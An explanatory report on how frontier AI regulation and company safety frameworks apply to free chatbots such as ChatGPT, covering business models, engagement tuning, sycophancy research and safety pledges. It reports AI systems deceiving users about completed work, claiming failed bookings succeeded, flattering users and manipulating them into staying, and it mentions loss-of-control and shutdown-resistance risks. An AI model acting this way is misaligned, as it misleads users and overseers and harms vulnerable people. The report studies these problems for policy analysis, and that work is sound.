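# How frontier AI safety regulation applies to free consumer chatbots

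## Free chatbots and the two kinds of safety rule

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Its rivals include Google's Gemini, Meta's Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude, and all four have free versions. These companies also train some of the most capable AI in the world, so two different sets of safety rules now apply to them. One set covers the underlying AI and the disasters it might help to cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The other covers the consumer service and the harm it may do to users such as lonely adults or thirteen-year-olds.

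### The model and the product

A model is a very large collection of numbers that the developer's computers adjust step by step, in a process called training, until the model predicts text and follows instructions well. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its day. "Highest capability" is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it.

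ChatGPT is a product, and a model is only one of its parts. OpenAI combines the model with hidden instructions that set the tone of the answers, a memory of earlier chats, web search, voice, filters that block some requests, a system that estimates whether a user is under 18, limits on daily messages and, on the cheaper plans, advertisements. OpenAI can change most of these without training anything new. It also sells access to its models to other companies, which build their own products with different instructions and limits.

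The distinction matters because some faults belong to the model and some to the product. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, a paid agent (a program that carries out tasks for the user, such as drafting emails). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra the day before, in part because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots runs on the earlier GPT-6 Astra instead. The deception would probably have appeared in every product that used the scrapped model. Product design, however, determines whether ChatGPT remembers a user's last bad night or puts an advertisement under the answer, and a bank could run the same model on its help desk with neither feature.

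A law can apply to something even narrower, such as a single function. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because of its search function. However, the chat interface does not necessarily search the web, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

### How a free chatbot pays

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT reached its first billion in under four years, compared with eight and a half for Facebook, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The figures for its rivals are older. Google reported more than 750 million monthly users for the Gemini app in February 2026, and Meta reported a billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025. Monthly counts include people who used the product only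 once that month, so neither figure is directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count. Anthropic has tended to report business customers (more than 300,000 in September 2025) rather than Claude users.

Few of ChatGPT's users pay. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that this is roughly one in twelve weekly users, which leaves about 1.1 billion people a week who pay nothing. The paying share is rising, but comparing the new total with the 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported in February 2026 overstates the increase, because the earlier figure excluded business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* also gives a February figure of 9 million paying business users. Including them brings the February total to about 59 million, or one in fifteen of the 900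 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI is a private company, and what outsiders know of its revenue comes mostly from leaks. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Bloomberg story with an anonymous source, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion. The commonly cited yearly figure is about $50 billion. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) gives that figure for the end of November, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, and adds that it had hardly changed in two months. The figure is an annualized run rate, which scales up revenue from a short recent period to twelve months. OpenAI's actual revenue over the past year is well below it, because the company was smaller for most of that time.

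A figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's revenue also circulated in September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes the gap to accounting. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100, while OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

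Consumers and businesses each bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Most of the consumer half must come from subscriptions, because advertising revenue is still small. A company in this position uses its free tier mainly to attract subscribers. People try the chatbot, run into its limits, and some upgrade.

Advertising is the newer source of income. OpenAI began showing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, to adults on the Free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads help pay for the computers behind the free service, and free users can switch them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or who its systems predict are under 18, and it keeps ads away from conversations about health,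 mental health and politics. On 18 August, it announced ads for 31 European countries in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). They started on 24 August, initially without personalization in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT ads hit Europe on Monday, but not the personalized kind*.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said ChatGPT ads were earning $2 billion a year on an annualized basis before the holiday season and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Even the higher figure is about 6% of OpenAI's run rate. It amounts to less than $3 a year for each of the 1.1 billion people who pay nothing, though this is a rough estimate because Go subscribers also see ads and many countries do not have them yet. OpenAI had an overall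 operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures also relayed by 凤凰网. That loss includes the cost of training new models and can't simply be attributed to free users, but it suggests that OpenAI is paying to keep its audience in the hope of earning from it later.

Free users also supply data. OpenAI may train future models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but it excludes business customers' data by default. It also uses conversations to choose ads, matching advertisers' offers to the topic of the chat and, if personalization is on, to signals from past use. When several ads fit, the choice depends on both relevance and advertisers' bids, which PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* describes as effectively an auction.

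Companies also want market share, because a company whose assistant people use habitually can sell them other things. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the launch of Dots that people should expect a mass-market version "for billions of people someday". Meta already gives away its agent, Muse, and plans to take a cut of the transactions users make through it.

These sources of income create different incentives. A subscriber on a flat fee costs the company more the more they chat, while a free user earns it more the more ads they see. OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers covers the content of those answers, but not how often people come back or how long they stay.

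### Catastrophe and harm to individual users

Rules for frontier models mostly address catastrophic risks. California's frontier law, SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Help with a weapon is misuse, because a person intends the harm. When a model acts against the wishes of the people running it, this is usually called loss of control.

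Other harms fall on individual users. A person may come to depend on a chatbot and withdraw from friends. A chatbot may encourage suicide in a user who talks about it, or fail to offer help. It may mislead users about whether it is human or about a product it recommends. It may expose children to sexual content or simulated romance. None of these harms requires a frontier model, and a small company can cause all of them with a model it rents from another company.

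Under SB 53, separate harms to individual users do not add up to a catastrophic risk, however many there are. If a chatbot seriously harmed one in a million of its weekly users, at ChatGPT's scale that would be 1,200 people a week, far more than the statute's threshold of 50. But the threshold applies to a single incident, and each of these cases would be a separate one. The kinds of incident listed in the statute also don't include a conversation that deepens one person's despair.

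The free tier matters for catastrophic misuse, but it matters a good deal more for harm to individuals. It gives people the company knows very little about access to a capable model, though the model has the same dangerous knowledge whether or not the user pays. For harm to individuals, the free tier matters more because it has the great majority of users, its users are the ones who see ads, and children are more likely to have a free account than the credit card needed for a paid one.

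Some problems fall under both kinds of rule. A model that lies about the work it has done is a nuisance to the customer and also a warning sign about whether the model can be controlled. The two kinds are also easy to confuse because two EU laws use the phrase "systemic risk" differently. The AI Act uses it to mean large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. In the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, it means risk to society from the design or use of a very large service, including risk to minors and to mental well-being.

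### What brings a company under a rule

Four facts about a company or its product decide which of these laws apply.

**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The state frontier laws start at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Compute is an imperfect measure of capability, since better methods produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has used the model. It also stays the same whether the developer sells the model, gives it away or keeps it in-house.

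**Company revenue** separates large developers from small ones. The state frontier laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million a year in revenue, including that of their affiliates. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI takes in that much in about five days, so the dispute over $50 billion or $70 billion doesn't affect whether it meets the threshold. But a young laboratory that trained a frontier model, gave it away and earned little would avoid those heaviest duties, however many people used its chatbot.

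**The number of users** matters most under the Digital Services Act, whose strictest tier begins at 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT had a reported 159 million for the six months to March 2026, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, compared with about 57 million for Reddit and 48 million for the games platform Roblox. The count includes both free and paying users, but ChatGPT's free users alone would pass the threshold. Even if all of its 100 million paying subscribers worldwide lived in the EU, 59 million of its users there would be free users.

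Most of the other rules depend on **what the product does**. State companion chatbot laws cover chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, though definitions vary by state. These laws apply to the operator, which is whoever makes the chatbot available, even if they didn't train the model. Consumer protection law is broader and covers unfair or deceptive conduct by almost any business.

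Price rarely determines whether a rule applies. The AI Act applies to models and systems that a company supplies commercially, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The Digital Services Act covers only services "normally provided for remuneration", but the EU's Court of Justice has long accepted advertising income as remuneration. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission obtained a $5 billion penalty from Facebook in 2019 over a service that was free to users. One exception concerns developers who publish their models under free and open-source licences. The AI Act exempts them from some duties, and they can lose that exemption by charging money. However, the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it is of little use to a frontier developer.

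| Law | Trigger | Enforcer | Family of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier AI laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Training compute, plus company revenue for the heaviest duties | State attorneys general | Catastrophic |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced general-purpose models | Training compute, or a Commission decision | European Commission, through its AI Office | Mainly catastrophic |
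| EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier | 45 million monthly EU users of a platform or search engine | European Commission, with national regulators | Individual users, and society more widely (elections, public security) |
| UK Online Safety Act | What the service does, such as search or letting users share content | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Individual users, especially children |
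| State companion chatbot laws | What the product does | State attorneys general, injured users or both, depending on the state | Individual users |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal Trade Commission | Individual users |

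## How chatbots are tuned for engagement and what studies find

A newly trained model's answers can be blunt, rambling or irrelevant. Developers turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on people's judgments of its answers, and then adjust the product around it. Some companies use both steps to try to raise engagement, meaning how often, how long and how persistently people use the product.

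Companies publish little about how they tune chatbots for engagement. The fullest account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company built 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users create these characters and chat with them for fun or companionship. The characters are separate from Meta's general assistant, so the paper shows how a company can tune a chatbot for engagement, but not that ChatGPT or Gemini is tuned the same way.

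### From ratings to a training signal

The process starts with comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same message and pick the better one, or in Meta's case the more engaging one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score. In the formula that Meta used, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

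P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Raters' approval can already diverge from the user's interests at this step, because raters see only the answer and don't find out whether the advice worked. If they lean even slightly towards answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses "sycophancy" to mean a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways, such as flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how training magnifies the problem. Developers choose how hard to push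 the model from its original behaviour towards high-scoring answers, and a harder push also amplifies the effect of any bias in the scores.

Developers also train chatbots on signals from users' behaviour. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used heart emojis, partly because they correlate with retention, and lists a return visit the next day as an alternative. These signals are plentiful but harder to interpret than a rater's judgment, because someone may reply within ten minutes whether the answer was helpful or wrong.

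Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A model trained on thumbs-ups therefore learns to flatter, much as ChatGPT did after the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Users also rarely reward clarifying questions, so the signal favours long answers instead. For these reasons Meta used the signals only to help pick good training examples, rather than training the chatbot directly on them.

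*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes experiments that trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. The chatbots learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage harmful choices, such as trying smoking, when this led to better feedback later in the conversation.

### Testing versions and lengthening use

Once a new version is ready, the company compares it with the old one in an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. Meta typically gave each version 10% of traffic for seven days. It measured breadth (how regularly people used the characters during the week) and depth (how much they used them if they used them at all). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did better than their predecessors. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

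The exception was a version that the reward model rated unusually highly. That version used far more emojis, and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that it had trained the model too hard to raise an imperfect score, and it became more cautious afterward.

An A/B test of this kind helps the company catch a reward model that misjudges what keeps people chatting, but it does not protect users from chatting too much. A person who gets an answer and leaves satisfied adds less to the depth measure than one who keeps talking until two in the morning. Meta also ran safety checks and tracked faults such as needless refusals and a preachy tone, but none of the main measures Nie and colleagues list records whether users were better off.

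Product features can also lengthen use. Meta let its model send pictures without users asking for them, and the version with this feature raised breadth by 2.1%, though it included other improvements too. Memory saves users from repeating themselves and gives them a reason not to switch to a rival. It may also make flattery worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research finding that context from earlier interactions often increases sycophancy. A persona gives users a character to return to. Follow-up questions can clarify a request or merely prolong the chat. Notifications can deliver reminders users asked for or just bring them back to the app. There is little public evidence on how much either adds to use.

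Some companion apps also try to stop people leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had an AI play the user on six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, chat briefly and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. In some replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that leaving would hurt it. In others, it ignored the goodbye, pressed the user with questions, or suggested that the user could not go without permission. General assistants may behave differently.

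### What the trials find

In the best-known trial of ordinary ChatGPT use, a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The team randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Participants received $100 for completing the study, according to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

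People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day on ChatGPT, about 11% more than the 5.6 minutes for those with the neutral voice. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes. For the same time spent, people with the engaging voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, though voice lost this advantage among people who used it longest.

Across all the groups, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it, and less social with other people, after adjusting for their starting levels. The associations were small, with regression coefficients of 0.03 on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.10 on a five-point dependence scale. They also don't show that the extra time caused these outcomes, because Fang and colleagues randomized the kind of chatbot but not the time people spent on it. People who were becoming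 lonelier may have chatted more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results don't show whether they would have been better off without it.

The experimental evidence on sycophancy is stronger. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, put 11,587 prompts to 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the vote had gone against the writer, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design, while the models did so 51% of the time. A friend might well be gentler with the writer than these voters were.

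They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was willing to disagree. After eight turns, the sycophantic chatbot's users rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, an increase of 25%. They were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, a decrease of 10%. The effects were larger when people only read a reply about an imaginary conflict.

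Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper. A company that optimizes for ratings or return visits would therefore tend to select the version that gives worse advice. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not significantly change its effect on their judgment, so a disclosure label alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The experiments measured only what people intended to do after a single exchange, not what they later did.

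Newer trials last longer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants discussed personal problems every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group had no AI. The sycophantic chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested five levels of how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user, and found that the effects depended on both that strength and the length of exposure. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) predicts lower well-being from sustained AI companionship, through reduced contact with people, but someone whose friendships were already failing could show the same pattern.

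### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment in a given week. It also tested how often its GPT-5 model responded as the company wanted in difficult conversations of each kind, before and after an update.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Desired responses, before and after |
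|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% |

The headcounts match those that Platformer calculated at the time. For suicidal planning, 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people. The same share of the 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 would be 1.8 million, but the estimate is more than a year old, and both the model and its users have changed. The rows can't be added to get a total because one person can show several signs.

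Even the original numbers are uncertain, because OpenAI's system has to find rare cases in an enormous amount of text. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who had no suicidal intent, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms among 800 million people. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases.

None of this shows that ChatGPT caused the distress. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal, and someone in crisis may turn to ChatGPT because it is free and available at any hour. To estimate an effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use it, or randomly give users different versions. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT does involve the product, but the 0.15% figure doesn't show how many of those people had withdrawn from friends because of it.

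### Evidence of benefit and of modest use

Chatbots can also relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) followed people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. They were less lonely after chatting, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins themselves felt caring. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial at several institutions, found that loneliness fell over a semester in both groups, but faster among people who had an AI well-being tool. Because the tool was designed to improve well-being, the trial is good evidence for tools of that kind but weaker evidence for general chatbots.

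Most of the evidence on learning comes from OpenAI itself. According to its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure would include a teenager who asks one factual question and spends the rest of the week chatting for company. OpenAI also reports "promising gains" in student performance from early evaluation of tools like Study Mode, which takes students through a problem step by step.

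OpenAI reports that teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). This is reassuring about the typical teenager, but an average is weak evidence about the heaviest users. OpenAI also found that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Many chats would have ended within five minutes anyway, so the figure is weak evidence that reminders work without a comparison group that saw none.

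### What a regulator could test

A regulator can already test what a chatbot writes. To measure sycophancy, it could give each product the same dilemmas and count endorsements, as Cheng and colleagues did. It could also ask people to rate conversations with *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which covers uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large gap, but those chatbots were designed to differ, and commercial products will differ less. Setting a limit is harder than testing because agreeing with the user is sometimes good advice. Enforcers of New York's ban on flattery for minors will face this problem.

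Crisis responses can be tested too. OpenAI's tests used more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category, and the company now publishes teen safety results when it releases models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). But OpenAI wrote both the tests and the standard for passing them, and its clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Such tests can reliably distinguish a model that usually fails from one that usually responds well, but a difference of two or three points between rival products probably means little.

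Outsiders can also check product features, though they need to agree on a method. The non-profit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen test accounts and found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when a teenager discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably finished by then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to work, 凤凰网 reports. McBain and colleagues, who studied mental health discussions in public chatbot conversations, want standardized reporting so that regulators can compare chatbots and track changes over time, according to Epocrates (2026).

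Long-term harm is much harder to test. Prompts can't show whether a design feature makes people dependent over a year, or whether a particular user would have been well without the chatbot. Finding out would take months of comparing randomly assigned groups in the real product and asking users about their sleep, friendships and mood. The companies are best placed to do this because they already run randomized tests to measure engagement.

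## Company safety frameworks and public pledges

The largest AI companies already test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, and most have promised in writing to hold a model back if their existing protections would not make it safe enough to release. A company makes these promises in its safety framework, a published document that lists the capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 companies with such frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies wrote these frameworks to address catastrophic risks, and they make most of their promises about consumer products elsewhere.

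### How a framework works

The first step in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is to choose which capabilities to track. A capability qualifies if it could plausibly cause severe harm, OpenAI can measure it, the harm would not be possible without frontier AI, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI currently tracks three capabilities, including help with biological and chemical weapons.

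A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021 could. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI tests how well the model can help at five stages, from the idea for a weapon to the weapon's release. It uses a version that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. If the scores are high, OpenAI may follow up with expert testing or laboratory studies.

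A "High" model needs safeguards before release, such as refusals that survive attempts to trick the model and monitoring that catches dangerous users. It also needs security against theft. OpenAI hasn't yet specified adequate safeguards for "Critical" models and promises to halt development until it has. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

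Test scores are only part of the basis for this decision. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but doesn't say how sure it must be that they work. An outside review from 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded for this reason that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a fair criticism of the framework's text, although OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it merely couldn't rule that out.

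OpenAI applies the process to every new frontier model and to changes that might bring a model to a dangerous threshold. Giving ChatGPT a warmer personality or a longer memory would rarely qualify, even if it greatly changed users' experience.

### Manipulation, flattery and dependence

Under the first version of its safety framework, from 2023, OpenAI graded models' persuasive ability from low to critical. It had also promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025), so it would have had to delay releasing a sufficiently persuasive model. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, explaining that persuasion risks did not meet the framework's criteria and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It now relies on usage rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and on investigations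 of influence operations.

Persuasion fits the criteria badly, because propaganda usually works slowly and society has time to respond. But OpenAI introduced these criteria in the same update, so it was judging persuasion by a definition it had just written. The change also mattered less for ordinary users than it might seem, because the old category covered a model's power to change people's minds, not whether users became attached to ChatGPT.

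Harmful manipulation reappeared as a listed risk in May 2026 in a second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which gives election interference and influence operations as examples. OpenAI wrote it to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for advanced models, and describes the older framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, so manipulation is unlikely to delay a launch. OpenAI thinks it may handle manipulation best by monitoring after release.

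Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so cause harm on a severe scale. Google may release such a model only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable. The risk of manipulation can therefore block a Gemini release, at least on paper, though Google calls the threshold exploratory.

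A Google representative, asked what the company was doing to limit the danger, pointed to tracking and new tests with human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) has since described how the tests work. Researchers record people's attitudes, randomly assign them to one of three groups, and then measure changes in their attitudes and behaviour. One group is a comparison group without AI, one uses a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, and one uses a model without that explicit steering. The tests measure both how often a model attempts manipulation and how well the manipulation works. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes manipulation among the risks the framework covers.

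Researchers could use much the same design to study emotional dependence, but Google's framework gives them no reason to. It treats manipulation as misuse, in which an outside "threat actor" exploits the model. If Google itself tuned Gemini to keep lonely people talking, that would not count as misuse under this definition because no outsider would be involved.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is narrower still. It covers only the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human survival, and Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Manipulation of users comes up in two of the policy's recommendations, one on AI that might sabotage the work of an AI company or a government and the other on AI that automates research. In both, evidence that a model doesn't tend to deceive or manipulate users helps to show that it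 won't cause a catastrophe on its own, but whether users depend on Claude is irrelevant to that argument.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* doesn't include manipulation among its three areas of risk. Meta promises a preliminary safety check before an A/B test only if the version being tested is likely to be more capable than earlier ones in an area of catastrophic risk. A version that merely kept Instagram users chatting longer, like those Meta tested for its AI characters, would not need this check.

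| Company | Risks with a threshold | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves AI | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
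| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also tests for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it as a dual-use capability, alongside weapons and hacking. This goes further than Meta or Anthropic do in their frameworks, but a test protects people only if a bad result can stop the launch, and assessing a capability is not a promise to do that.

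None of the four frameworks in the table has a threshold for emotional reliance or sycophancy.

### When a rival releases first

Safeguards take time and money, and a company that adopts them may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all allowed for this risk in their safety frameworks.

OpenAI says it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind reasons that if similarly capable models are available with few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It treats this as one factor in its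 review, not a separate exception.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, separating its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

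Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. When a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

The argument about marginal risk is reasonable for any one company, because one more dangerous model adds less risk when several already exist. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, protections across the industry could fall to a little above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival would slow this decline but not prevent it.

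### Promises about the product

Companies make separate promises about how their chatbots treat people. Some are in behaviour specifications, which describe how a model should act. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns against optimizing for engagement or reliance. Meta has promised a specification covering topics such as honesty and when to refuse a request, and says it will publish test results on how well each frontier model follows it.

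OpenAI has come closest to a rule that could stop a launch over sycophancy. In May 2025, after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, it promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. These changes address the harm to users more directly than anything in the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI didn't name a score that would block a launch, so outsiders can't tell whether a given launch should have gone ahead.

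OpenAI has also promised to show teenagers no ads and to alert parents when a teenager whose account is linked to theirs seems to be at risk. Outsiders can check some of these promises with test accounts, as Common Sense Media did with the parental alerts, or by comparing a chatbot's answers with the company's specification.

Outsiders can't see which engagement metric led a company to choose one version of a chatbot over another, or what its internal tests found about users' well-being. Outside review is better developed for catastrophic risks. OpenAI may bring in third parties to test the capabilities it tracks, and Anthropic promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures. To check consumer promises in the same way, an auditor would need access to the companies' A/B tests.

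### Joint pledges

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The pledge concerned severe risks from frontier models, not consumer harm. Many of today's frameworks date from the months after the summit.

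The summit pledge had no penalty for companies that broke it. In March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without the usual safety report. Critics said this broke both the summit pledge and the promises Google made at the White House in July 2023, according to a Fortune report (2025). The critics could embarrass Google, but neither pledge gave anyone the power to fine it or order it to publish the safety report.

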